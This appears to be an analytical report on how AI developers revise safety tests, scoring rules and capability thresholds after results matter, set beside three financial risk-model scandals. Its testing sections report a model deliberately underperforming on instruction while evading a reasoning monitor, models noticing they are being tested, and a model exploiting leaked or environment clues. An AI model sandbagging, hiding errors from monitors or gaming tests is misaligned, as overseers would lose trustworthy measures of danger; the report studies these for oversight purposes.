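# Controlling changes to AI safety tests and thresholds once their results have consequences

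## How AI safety tests lead to decisions, and what can change

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping a beginner make a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computers on its own. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and, increasingly, during development. Several of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links test results to decisions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had its Preparedness Framework since December 2023.

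The core of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company promises to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. At the "High" level, OpenAI must generally have strong safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development, and must halt development if it has not yet worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI (2026) still describes this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, alongside a separate document on California and EU rules.

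These promises have begun to affect development and release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that recent test results for a forthcoming model, Astra, did not let the company rule out Critical cyber ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported that Astra was Critical and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In November, OpenAI rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement as well, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

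### From a threat to a decision

Seven links connect a worry about a danger to a decision about a model, and one of the biology tests OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra contains all seven.

The process starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might do harm and what currently stops them. For its High level in biology, OpenAI worries about novices with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, one of the main obstacles is probably a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit skill that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. The rest of the process depends on this hypothesis.

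The *tasks* that test the hypothesis are 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, on the five stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote them. Some are so obscure that only people who have tried the procedure know the answer. Neither organisation has published the questions, so they should not be in a model's training data.

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get the model's best performance. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined user could extract. Results depend heavily on which version is tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, the nonprofit SecureBio (2026) described testing several variants of one model with different safeguards.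 An early variant rarely refused requests on a test of evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and the next variant refused every request.

*Grading*, or deciding which answers are correct, is easy for multiple-choice questions, but refusals complicate the score. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous biology questions, and GPT-6 Astra declined many of the 60. The *scoring rule* determines how those refusals affect the final number. Counting every refusal as a failure gives 63.33%, equivalent to 38 questions. Counting every refusal as a success, as OpenAI does to get a cautious upper bound, gives 90.00%, equivalent to 54. SecureBio excluded refused questions when scoring its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. The same rule here would drop 16 questions and give 38 of 44, or about 86%.

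The *threshold* for this test is 80%, the score a group of experts gets when its most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer. So the same model answers score below the threshold under one scoring rule and above it under the other two.

The last step is the *consequence*, which at OpenAI depends on more than one test. The company ran four tests for the High level in biology. GPT-6 Astra crossed the threshold on three of them with refusals counted as successes, and would have crossed it on two without counting them that way. Such results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can also weigh other evidence, including how sound the tests are. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High, as a precaution.

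### One model, seven ways under the line

Take an invented model that solves 104 of 200 tasks on its first attempt, which is 52%. The developer's framework sets the line at 50%, and a model at or above it needs stronger safeguards before release. Five fewer solved tasks would put this one at 49.5%. A change at any of the seven links can have the same effect:

| Link | What the developer changes | Result for the same model |
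|---|---|---|
| Threat model | It no longer considers one route to the harm dangerous and drops the 40 tasks about it, of which the model had solved 30 | 74 of 160 (46.3%) |
| Tasks | It removes 20 tasks whose answers may have leaked, of which the model had solved 16 | 88 of 180 (48.9%) |
| Elicitation | It halves the time allowed for each task, and the model solves eight fewer | 96 of 200 (48%) |
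| Grading | It brings in a stricter grader, which rejects six solutions that the old one accepted | 98 of 200 (49%) |
| Scoring rule | It counts a task only if the model solves it twice in two attempts, which happens 92 times | 92 of 200 (46%) |
| Threshold | It moves the line from 50% to 55% | 52%, now below the line |
| Consequence | It keeps the test and the line, but treats the result as background information | 52%, with no effect |

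An outsider would probably notice the new threshold but could easily miss the shorter time limit unless the developer mentioned it. Small changes can also add up. Losing three solutions to a stricter grader and two to a shorter time limit lowers the count from 104 to 99.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations that inform a threshold decision under one heading and "additional informational assessments" under another. This sensible distinction makes the basis of a decision easier to follow. It also means that a developer could take a test out of the decision by moving it from the first heading to the second, without changing any of its tasks.

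### Good reasons to change a test

Any change in the table could also be justified. Tests can become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer tell them apart. OpenAI dropped two older cyber tests from its assessment of GPT-6 Astra for that reason. It is considering doing the same with two of its four High-level biology tests, including the 60 questions on tacit knowledge.

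GPT-6 Astra passed both of the biology tests that may be dropped, so removing them would lower its tally from three of four to one of two. That result would be convenient, though there is also a good reason to remove them, because saturated tests are useless for ranking models. But a threshold only requires a test to show that a model is over a danger line, and a saturated test can still do that as long as passing it means what it meant when the experts set the line.

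Leaked answers are another reason to change a test. ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different flaw that it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 flaws that became public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. A test can also reveal part of the answer through its own setup. In a protein test, the model had to identify which of five candidate molecules bind to a target, and OpenAI did not tell it how many do. Some interim versions worked out that exactly one does, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true".

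Faulty tasks are harder to spot. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets the code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. Automated tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fix works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 older problems, after three engineers had reviewed each one. The set was also a safety test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks alone as a key component of the Medium risk level for autonomy in the company's framework at the time.

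OpenAI gave up the test on February 23, 2026. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), rests largely on an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks were too narrow and rejected working fixes, in one case because the fix lacked a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the checks were too wide and covered features the description did not ask for. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

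The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500, so if none of them is fairly solvable, a model cannot legitimately score much above 84%. The best published score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The answers had also leaked. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and every one could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

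Faulty checks understate a model's ability and leaked answers overstate it, so fixing the checks raises scores and fixing the leaks lowers them. A developer that wanted a low score on a danger test could fix the leaks promptly and delay fixing the checks. In this case OpenAI stopped reporting the results and recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro. Others still run the old test, including Epoch AI, a research group whose results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed" and covers 484 of the 500 problems. In February 2026 Epoch AI also upgraded the software through which models work on the problems, and such an upgrade can change scores even if the models stay the same.

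A newer worry is that models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a caveat about technology that "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI has measured part of this ability. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. The model was following instructions, so the results show that it can underperform deliberately, but not whether it would do so unprompted. A similar drop of 16 points would lower the invented model's score from 52% to 36%. A test method designed when models could not do this may need different elicitation,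 or a scoring rule that assumes the worst case.

Finally, tests and thresholds can change as people learn more about the threat. OpenAI used to test for Critical biological ability partly by having models design DNA sequences and treating another program's predictions as correct. A model could have scored well just by learning to imitate that program's mistakes. OpenAI is replacing this test and the leaky protein test with three that use unpublished laboratory measurements. It set the new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, admits that setting them was difficult, and expects to revise both the methods and the thresholds.

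### Who controls the method

OpenAI wrote the framework that applied to GPT-6 Astra, chose the tests, set the thresholds and made the decision. It also bore the consequences of a result over a threshold. Other developers with voluntary frameworks are in much the same position. This arrangement matters even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose staff see that the model solved 104 of 200 tasks, or 52%, and then look for faulty tasks mainly among the ones it solved. If they find and remove nine that are genuinely faulty, the score falls to 95 out of 191, just under a 50% threshold, even though each removal was correct.

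Forbidding changes once testing has begun would keep bad tests in force. A developer that had frozen its methods in August 2024 would still be judging autonomy by SWE-bench Verified, even though its answers have leaked. A frozen test with faulty checks could also keep a dangerous model below the threshold indefinitely. Anthropic leaves more room for change. It calls its policy a "living document" and writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This allows it to adopt better tests as they are developed, but also to choose a test after seeing the result.

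The difficult changes are therefore those made after a method's results have begun to determine what happens to a model in development or use. Such a revision is a *mid-deployment change*, even if the public cannot use the model yet. It is *loosening* if it makes it easier for a model to stay below a threshold or meet a requirement, and *tightening* if it makes this harder. The same kind of edit can do either, depending on whether the developer needs a low score or a high one. Dropping the hardest tasks from a test of dangerous ability raises the model's score, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold, so the change is tightening. Dropping the hardest attacks from a test of safeguards also raises the score, but this makes the requirement easier to meet, so the change is loosening.

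OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench was a mid-deployment change, since the company built it after seeing Astra score 100% on ExploitBench. The new test supported the finding that Astra was Critical. If Astra had done badly on it, the change would have become an argument for releasing the model with weaker safeguards, even though OpenAI would have had the same good reason for making it.

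## Three financial cases in which a change of method hid risk

Banks and credit rating agencies faced this problem long before AI developers did. They estimate possible losses with a *risk model*, a calculation they usually design themselves, and an unwelcome result can cost them a lot of money. In each of three cases between 2007 and 2012, people inside a firm knew of a calculation that gave a less favorable result than the one outsiders relied on. US investigators later obtained emails, handwritten notes and sworn testimony, so the record of who decided what is unusually detailed.

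### JPMorgan: a new risk model in the middle of a breach

In January 2012, the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was over its risk limit. The office held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The limit applied to *value-at-risk*, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period. For example, a one-day value-at-risk of $100 million at 95% confidence means that losses should exceed $100 million on only about one trading day in 20.

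The main official account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In passages reprinted by the news site Common Dreams (2013), the subcommittee's staff found that managers, risk staff and traders received regular reports of breached limits, but mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. People in the office also criticized the risk measurements and proposed changes that would lower them. After analysts concluded that the existing risk model overstated the danger, the office "hurriedly" switched to another in late January, while still in breach.

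The new risk model cut the calculated risk by 50%, according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate inquiry by the investment site Insider Monkey. Switching models did not change the positions.

A risk committee at the bank approved the new risk model, according to the magazine CFO's report on the bank's own task force. An internal review group found that staff were running the calculation on spreadsheets and called this "error prone", but the bank never automated it. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job.

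The task force later found a mistake in one of the spreadsheets. A formula was meant to subtract an old rate from a new one and divide the difference by their average, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. Value-at-risk depends on how much prices and rates move, so a formula that halves the movements also lowers the risk estimate, although the task force could not say by how much.

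Outsiders learned of the switch late because the bank's April results included the lower value-at-risk without mentioning that the method had changed. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* recorded concern that the disclosure was inadequate. By April 17, the office had been over another of its risk limits for 71 days and was exceeding it by 1,074%. The bank revoked the new risk model in May, after the scandal broke. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

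In its *CIO Task Force Update* of July 2012, JPMorgan conceded that the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems had been poor. Its task force then blamed operational errors in the new risk model for masking the losses, as GlobalCapital reported in *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. That explanation is compatible with the Senate staff's emphasis on pressure to lower the measured risk, because people trying to end a breach would probably have found the spreadsheet error within days if it had doubled the measured risk instead.

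### Moody's: a correction that stopped at the old ratings

A rating agency grades how likely investors are to get their money back. Moody's highest grade is Aaa, and each step down is called a notch. In 2006 Moody's had to grade a new product, the constant proportion debt obligation. Its issuer sold insurance against defaults by companies in a broad index, used leverage to multiply the gains and losses, and promised noteholders a high fixed return for ten years. Moody's built a risk model for the product and rated the first notes Aaa in September. By the end of the year it had rated notes from 12 issuers.

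In January 2007, a US investment bank's calculation for one of these deals did not match Moody's. A Moody's analyst in New York investigated and found a coding error. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), the US securities regulator, later reported that the error had raised the risk model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for 11 of the 12 issuers, whose notes had a face value of just under $1 billion. Three notches below Aaa is Aa3.

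Moody's corrected the code on February 12 but left the existing ratings unchanged. A committee of senior staff, which met in France and the UK, had to decide what to do about them. On January 24, one member had emailed the chair about "an important reputation risk issue" and suggested that the committee could "minimize ratings impact and accept unstressed parameters" within a plausible range. The committee could thus offset the correction by choosing gentler assumptions elsewhere. If the correction lowered a rating by three notches and the new assumptions raised it by three, the rating would stay the same and nobody outside Moody's would ask about a bug. The SEC did not report that the committee took up this idea.

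On April 27, the committee voted against any downgrade. Its members reasoned that the notes were performing well, so a downgrade would have no visible justification unless Moody's announced the error. They also considered bad press about another Moody's method and the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and they did not want to prove a competitor right. Moody's own principles ruled out all these reasons by committing the firm not to hold back a rating action because of its potential effect on Moody's, an issuer or an investor.

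In June, Moody's applied to the SEC for registration and included those principles as a description of how it worked. The executive who certified the application did not know what the committee had done. The committee did not begin to downgrade the notes until January 2008, when it cited recent market movements. The SEC said the reasons it gave "effectively concealed" the earlier decision. The error became public on May 20, when the *Financial Times* reported it from internal documents. Moody's investigated, admitted in July that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers.

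SEC staff had recommended a civil case, according to Fortune (2010). The commission declined to bring a fraud case because its jurisdiction was in doubt, since the committee had met in Europe and banks had marketed the notes there. Instead, the commission published a report of investigation, in which it concluded that committee members had believed they could break the firm's procedures undetected. It also warned other rating agencies that they needed effective internal controls, which Congress had by then made compulsory.

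### Standard & Poor's: ratings from one formula, published figures from another

Standard & Poor's (S&P), a competitor of Moody's, rates bonds backed by pools of loans on offices, shops, hotels and other commercial buildings. The lowest-ranked bonds absorb losses on the loans first, which protects the top-ranked bonds, rated AAA, S&P's highest rating. If 20% of a $1 billion pool ranks below the AAA bonds, the pool must lose $200 million before AAA bondholders lose anything. The issuer wants this cushion to be thin so that it can sell more of the pool as AAA bonds, which fetch the best prices. The issuer also chooses which agency rates the bonds and pays for the rating.

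S&P sized the cushion partly from *debt service coverage*, a building's yearly net cash flow divided by the yearly payments on its loan. It calculated the payments by multiplying the loan by a "constant", the percentage of the loan that the borrower pays each year in interest and principal. In 2009, S&P published a table of constants, such as 8.25% for offices and 10% for hotels. These were usually higher than what borrowers paid, which made the calculation stricter. By March 2010, S&P's rule was to use the higher of the published and actual constants. In December 2010, the group that rated new deals replaced the published constant with the average of the two.

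In an invented example, a borrower has a $10 million loan on an office building worth $9.5 million. The building brings in $800,000 a year, and the borrower's actual loan constant is 6.75%. S&P's risk model counted a loan as defaulting during its term if coverage was below 1 and the loan exceeded the building's value.

| Constant | Yearly payments | Coverage | Default during the term? |
|---|---|---|---|
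| Published: 8.25% | $825,000 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Average of the two: 7.50% | $750,000 | 1.07 | No |
| Actual: 6.75% | $675,000 | 1.19 | No |

Under the new formula, this loan is no longer expected to default during its term, although nothing about the loan or the building has changed. It could still fail a separate test of whether the borrower can repay the balance at the end. Across a pool, fewer expected defaults mean a smaller cushion. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2018) reports the effect on eight deals that S&P rated with this formula in 2011. In seven of them, the cushion was 4.37 to 7.5 percentage points smaller than under the disclosed method, a cut of 25% to 55%.

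Barbara Duka, who ran the group, wanted the change, but her reason is disputed. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2015), enforcement staff alleged that she loosened the formula to win business. They cited an email in which she blamed a lost deal on feedback that was "much more conservative than the other rating agencies". In the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017), administrative law judge James Grimes, who heard the case over nine days, found no evidence of a commercial motive. He noted that the group had so much work by early 2011 that Duka considered turning deals away.

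Her analysts also had a reasonable argument. Nearly all the loans had fixed rates, so a recession would not raise the payments, and the risk model already assumed lower cash flows. One analyst testified that the model had begun to predict that every loan would default. The published constants were also open to question. A committee had written numbers on a whiteboard and revised them until they seemed about right, and the 2009 article did not make clear how S&P would use them.

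S&P had a procedure for such changes. After its poor record before the financial crisis, it had separated the people who wrote the rating criteria from those who rated deals. A change to the criteria had to go through five steps, including research, approval and publication, but "interpretations" of the criteria were exempt. On December 14, 2010, Duka and a colleague met Frank Parisi, the acting criteria officer, and apparently nobody took notes. Duka testified that Parisi approved the average as an interpretation, but Parisi testified that he approved nothing. Grimes concluded from later emails that Parisi had approved it. The firm's chief credit officer, who had helped write the procedure, thought that a new formula for every deal was plainly a change to the criteria.

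Another team at S&P was reviewing the risk model at the time. An analyst in Duka's group testified that this team was probably examining a version that still contained the old formula. The team's final report, in June 2011, referred vaguely to "a combination" of actual and published constants. None of the senior people who received the report is on record as objecting.

Parisi and Duka did agree that he had told her to document the change, but the eight reports S&P published for investors did not document it. The report on a Morgan Stanley deal gave a constant of 8.46% and coverage of 1.20, both from the old formula, although S&P had set the cushion using 7.62% and 1.33 and had given those figures to the issuer. An added sentence said that S&P would "consider both" constants, which was also true of the old method. Analysts blamed the mismatch on copying and pasting from earlier reports, and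 Duka denied trying to mislead anyone.

In July 2011, S&P gave a preliminary AAA rating to bonds in a Goldman Sachs deal with a cushion of 14.5%. The SEC staff estimated that the published method would have required about 20%, or an extra $55 million on a $1 billion pool. Investors complained about the low cushion before they knew about the formula. Senior managers investigated, and S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings of that deal and one other. It later reviewed the remaining deals and announced that their ratings were consistent with its definitions, but it still did not tell investors that the method had changed, according to the law blog SEC Actions.

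The main case ended in January 2015. S&P admitted certain facts, but not that it had broken the law, and agreed to stop rating such deals for a year. It paid a $35 million penalty and $7 million in returned profits and interest, according to NYU Law's *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services*. Grimes found Duka negligent for failing to ensure that investors learned of the change, and dismissed the other charges. A Supreme Court ruling then entitled Duka to a new hearing. She settled in 2018 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, which were again limited to negligence, and paid $7,500.

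### Two more changes at S&P

Two other SEC orders against S&P, issued on the same day in 2015, show how hard it is to judge a change by its direction or even by its merits. The three cases cost S&P more than $58 million, plus $19 million to New York and Massachusetts (SEC, 2015).

The first order concerns a change that looked like a tightening. After losing much of its business in commercial mortgage bonds, S&P rewrote its criteria in 2012, raising the target cushion for AAA bonds from 19% to about 20%. It supported the target with a study of mortgage losses in the Great Depression. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Standard & Poor's Ratings Services* (2015), the senior employee who carried out the study first calculated losses above 50%, and later settled on about 29.5%. He asked in his notes how to reconcile this with the 20% benchmark. After discussions with the ratings group, he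 left out defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve. Many of those had the worst losses, and without them the results supported 20%.

He told a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch", but in his self-evaluation he wrote of balancing "the best theoretical solution and the best business solution". S&P had tested the new criteria on eight deals of the relevant kind, and the cushion averaged 18.8%, with a low of 14.8%. The firm retracted the article and paid $15 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

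In the residential mortgage case, S&P broke its rules to make a change it later judged mostly right. A pool's expected losses depend on how many loans default and how much is lost on each. If 10% of the loans default, a 40% loss on each means a 4% loss for the pool, and a 20% loss on each means 2%. In August 2012, S&P published an assumed loss of 40% per defaulted loan for one class of older pools. Its analysts soon concluded that this was too high for pools of older loans with short repayment periods. A criteria officer agreed by email to 20% for a narrow group of them, under a clause that allowed extra analysis in limited circumstances.

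The SEC found in a separate order, also titled *In the Matter of Standard & Poor's Ratings Services* (2015), that the analysts went on to use lower assumptions in reviewing about 150 deals. Senior criteria staff wrote in early 2013 that the clause was only for unique situations, but the analysts kept using the lower assumptions for another year. In August 2014, S&P's highest criteria board decided that these assumptions had been appropriate in the vast majority of cases. S&P had reported the problem itself, and paid $1 million for bypassing its change procedure and for incomplete records and disclosure.

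Following the procedure was also slow, and a slow control gives people a reason to avoid it. S&P's committees took more than a year to agree on new assumptions. When the analysts largely stopped using the lower assumptions in January 2014, reviews of the affected bonds piled up, and investors had to rely on older ratings in the meantime.

### What the cases share

Each firm had a real technical question to answer. JPMorgan's analysts thought the old risk model was too conservative, Moody's had a real bug, and S&P's constants were harsher than the loans seemed to justify. Each firm also had a stake in the answer, and technical and self-interested motives are very hard to separate afterwards. In the Duka case, the SEC's staff and its judge had the same emails and reached opposite conclusions about why she had made the change. A rule that applies only to changes made in bad faith would therefore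 be close to useless, because reviewers would have to settle the motive before they could apply it.

All three firms had reviewers, and more than one of them saw part of the problem. The review group at JPMorgan knew about the spreadsheets. The committee at Moody's knew everything, but its members were protecting the firm's reputation and their own. S&P's criteria officer gave an approval that he later denied, while the team checking the risk model probably had the wrong version. Banking supervisors have since written detailed guidance on validating risk models, but another reviewer would not obviously have helped any of these firms. They needed a reviewer who had the current version, could reject the change, and had to record the decision in writing.

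JPMorgan and S&P adopted looser methods, while Moody's adopted a stricter one but applied it only to new ratings. Moody's record of code changes would have looked exemplary, with a bug found in January and fixed in February. Only a list of the ratings that the old code had produced would have shown the failure.

The cases also differ in how much harm followed. JPMorgan lost billions of dollars, although the trades caused the losses and the risk model only made them easier to miss. A thin cushion does no damage if the loans are repaid, and the findings against Duka rest on misleading information given to investors, not on any losses they had.

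### Where the comparison with AI testing is weak

JPMorgan could compare its new risk model's estimates with actual gains and losses every trading day, and the model lasted less than four months. AI safety tests have no comparable check against real outcomes. Suppose a developer loosens a biology test and releases a model that could help a novice make a weapon. If no novice tries, the following years look the same as they would if the model were harmless. If someone does try, investigators may never learn which model helped. A year without a known attack after a test is loosened is therefore weak evidence that the change was sound.

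Losses exposed only one of the three cases. Moody's found its error because an investment bank had made its own calculation, and the public found out because somebody leaked documents. Investors in the S&P case could see that 14.5% was a thin cushion without knowing how S&P had arrived at it. AI testing could also have outsiders who check the calculations and readers who question the results, but both checks would be weaker. Outside testers need access to the model and to comparable tasks, and developers have good reasons to keep dangerous questions secret. Few readers of a system card would lose money if a biology score were wrong.

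In finance, the thing being tested, such as a pool of mortgages, also stays the same when the formula changes, so the effect of the change is simple to calculate. An AI developer often changes the model and the test within the same few weeks, so a lower danger score may come from either. Finance also has a history of losses to use in setting thresholds, although the Depression study shows how far an analyst can distort that history. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so choosing an 80% threshold over a 70% one depends much more on judgment.

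One difference favours the AI developers. The people at JPMorgan and Moody's kept unwelcome results out of sight, whereas OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and accepted a delay. This is evidence of good faith in that decision, but it is weaker evidence about changes of method, because outsiders can see when a developer says it has crossed a threshold but not when a changed test has kept a result below one.

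## What AI developers have changed so far

Changes to AI developers' thresholds are easier to follow than those at JPMorgan and S&P, which investigators had to reconstruct from internal emails and sworn testimony. Anthropic (2026) keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on a public page, with marked-up comparisons for most of the later ones. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the final five months. It also gives reasons for the changes, though often in only a sentence or two. Outsiders have to work out the effects themselves, and changing a few words can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

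### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

The threshold Anthropic has rewritten most often covers AI that can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Such AI could bring on the other dangers described in the policy faster than anyone can prepare for them.

| Version | Condition for crossing | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or it dramatically speeds up progress | Tightening: a new threshold |
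| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two conditions, now separate thresholds with separate safeguards | Mostly clarifying |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Loosening: the entry-level condition is gone |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI progress itself must double, and doubling researchers' productivity is not enough | Loosening, on one reading of 3.0 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere does not count | Loosening, on one reading of 3.1 |

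When Anthropic added this threshold in 2024, it also downgraded an older one, for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Reaching the older threshold would have required ASL-3, Anthropic's name for stronger protections against misuse and theft. It became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first chose, did not justify ASL-3.

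Version 2.0 also removed specific tests from the policy. Instead of running tests named in advance, Anthropic would argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That is a real problem, but under this solution new tests no longer appear as policy changes, so the public record since 2024 is mostly about thresholds.

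Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy split the AI research threshold in two, so that automating an entry-level researcher's job no longer had the same consequences as dramatically accelerating AI progress. The same version also made a less conspicuous change that probably mattered more. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise because, it said, thresholds do not naturally come in levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The old promise would have required it to define the next level's tests by then.

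The biggest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0, which had no entry-level threshold. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like.

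The consequences of crossing a threshold also became weaker. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits at the automated-research threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. Anthropic describes those goals as "not hard commitments".

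Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and fix what had not. Its main argument was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

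The competition argument could justify weaker consequences, but it does not explain why Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold. A better defense is that the threshold had lost much of its practical use. Crossing it required a written case about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. But since Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risk for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and version 3.0 made regular risk reports compulsory. Outsiders could still have used the threshold to learn when AI became able to do a junior researcher's job.

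Readers soon noticed that the new condition was ambiguous. "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity might barely speed up progress if AI let researchers design twice as many experiments but they still had to wait for the same number of chips. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the overall rate, which is harder to double. It wrote on its policy page that the edit did not significantly change the substance, although the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to match the company's intent.

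Both descriptions are defensible because the old wording was unclear. The choice mattered within days, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, an index of AI capabilities was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one placed the turning point. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than ever before.

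### The July 2026 edit in numbers

Version 3.4 defines a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computing grows ninefold. A doubled rate would therefore mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a single year.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the baseline. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that effective computing had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so a doubled rate, or two years' growth in one, meant roughly 1,000-fold. The ninefold figure is an illustration, and Anthropic has not set the threshold at 81-fold.

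The July text requires progress to be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

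Suppose that the fastest sustained pace before AI began to help was 10 units of progress a year:

| Situation | Pace without AI's help | Actual pace | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 4 | 10 | No: 2.5 times the pace without AI, but no faster than before |
| AI speeds up steady research | 10 | 20 | Possibly: double on both comparisons |
| Extra staff and chips do much of the work | 14 | 20 | No: double the earlier pace, but only 1.4 times the pace without AI |

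The top row is the case Anthropic set out to settle. Its staff had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if progress stayed constant or slowed but was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate. The company argued that if AI only offsets a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue as it is. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

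This reasoning is coherent, but it makes the threshold a poor warning of how much a company depends on its AI. In the top row, AI accounts for six of the ten units, and humans may already struggle to check its work. The slowdown could also end. If new chips raised the pace without AI from 4 back to 10, and AI still multiplied it by 2.5, actual progress would jump from 10 to 25, well past the threshold, even though the AI had not improved. Anthropic could announce the crossing earlier if it saw this coming, because its policy covers expected doublings as well as observed ones.

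### November 2026: a threshold met without a model

That provision became important within four months. In July, Anthropic judged that its new Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each of the two capability thresholds that the company had recently reworded. Anthropic wrote in that report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures.

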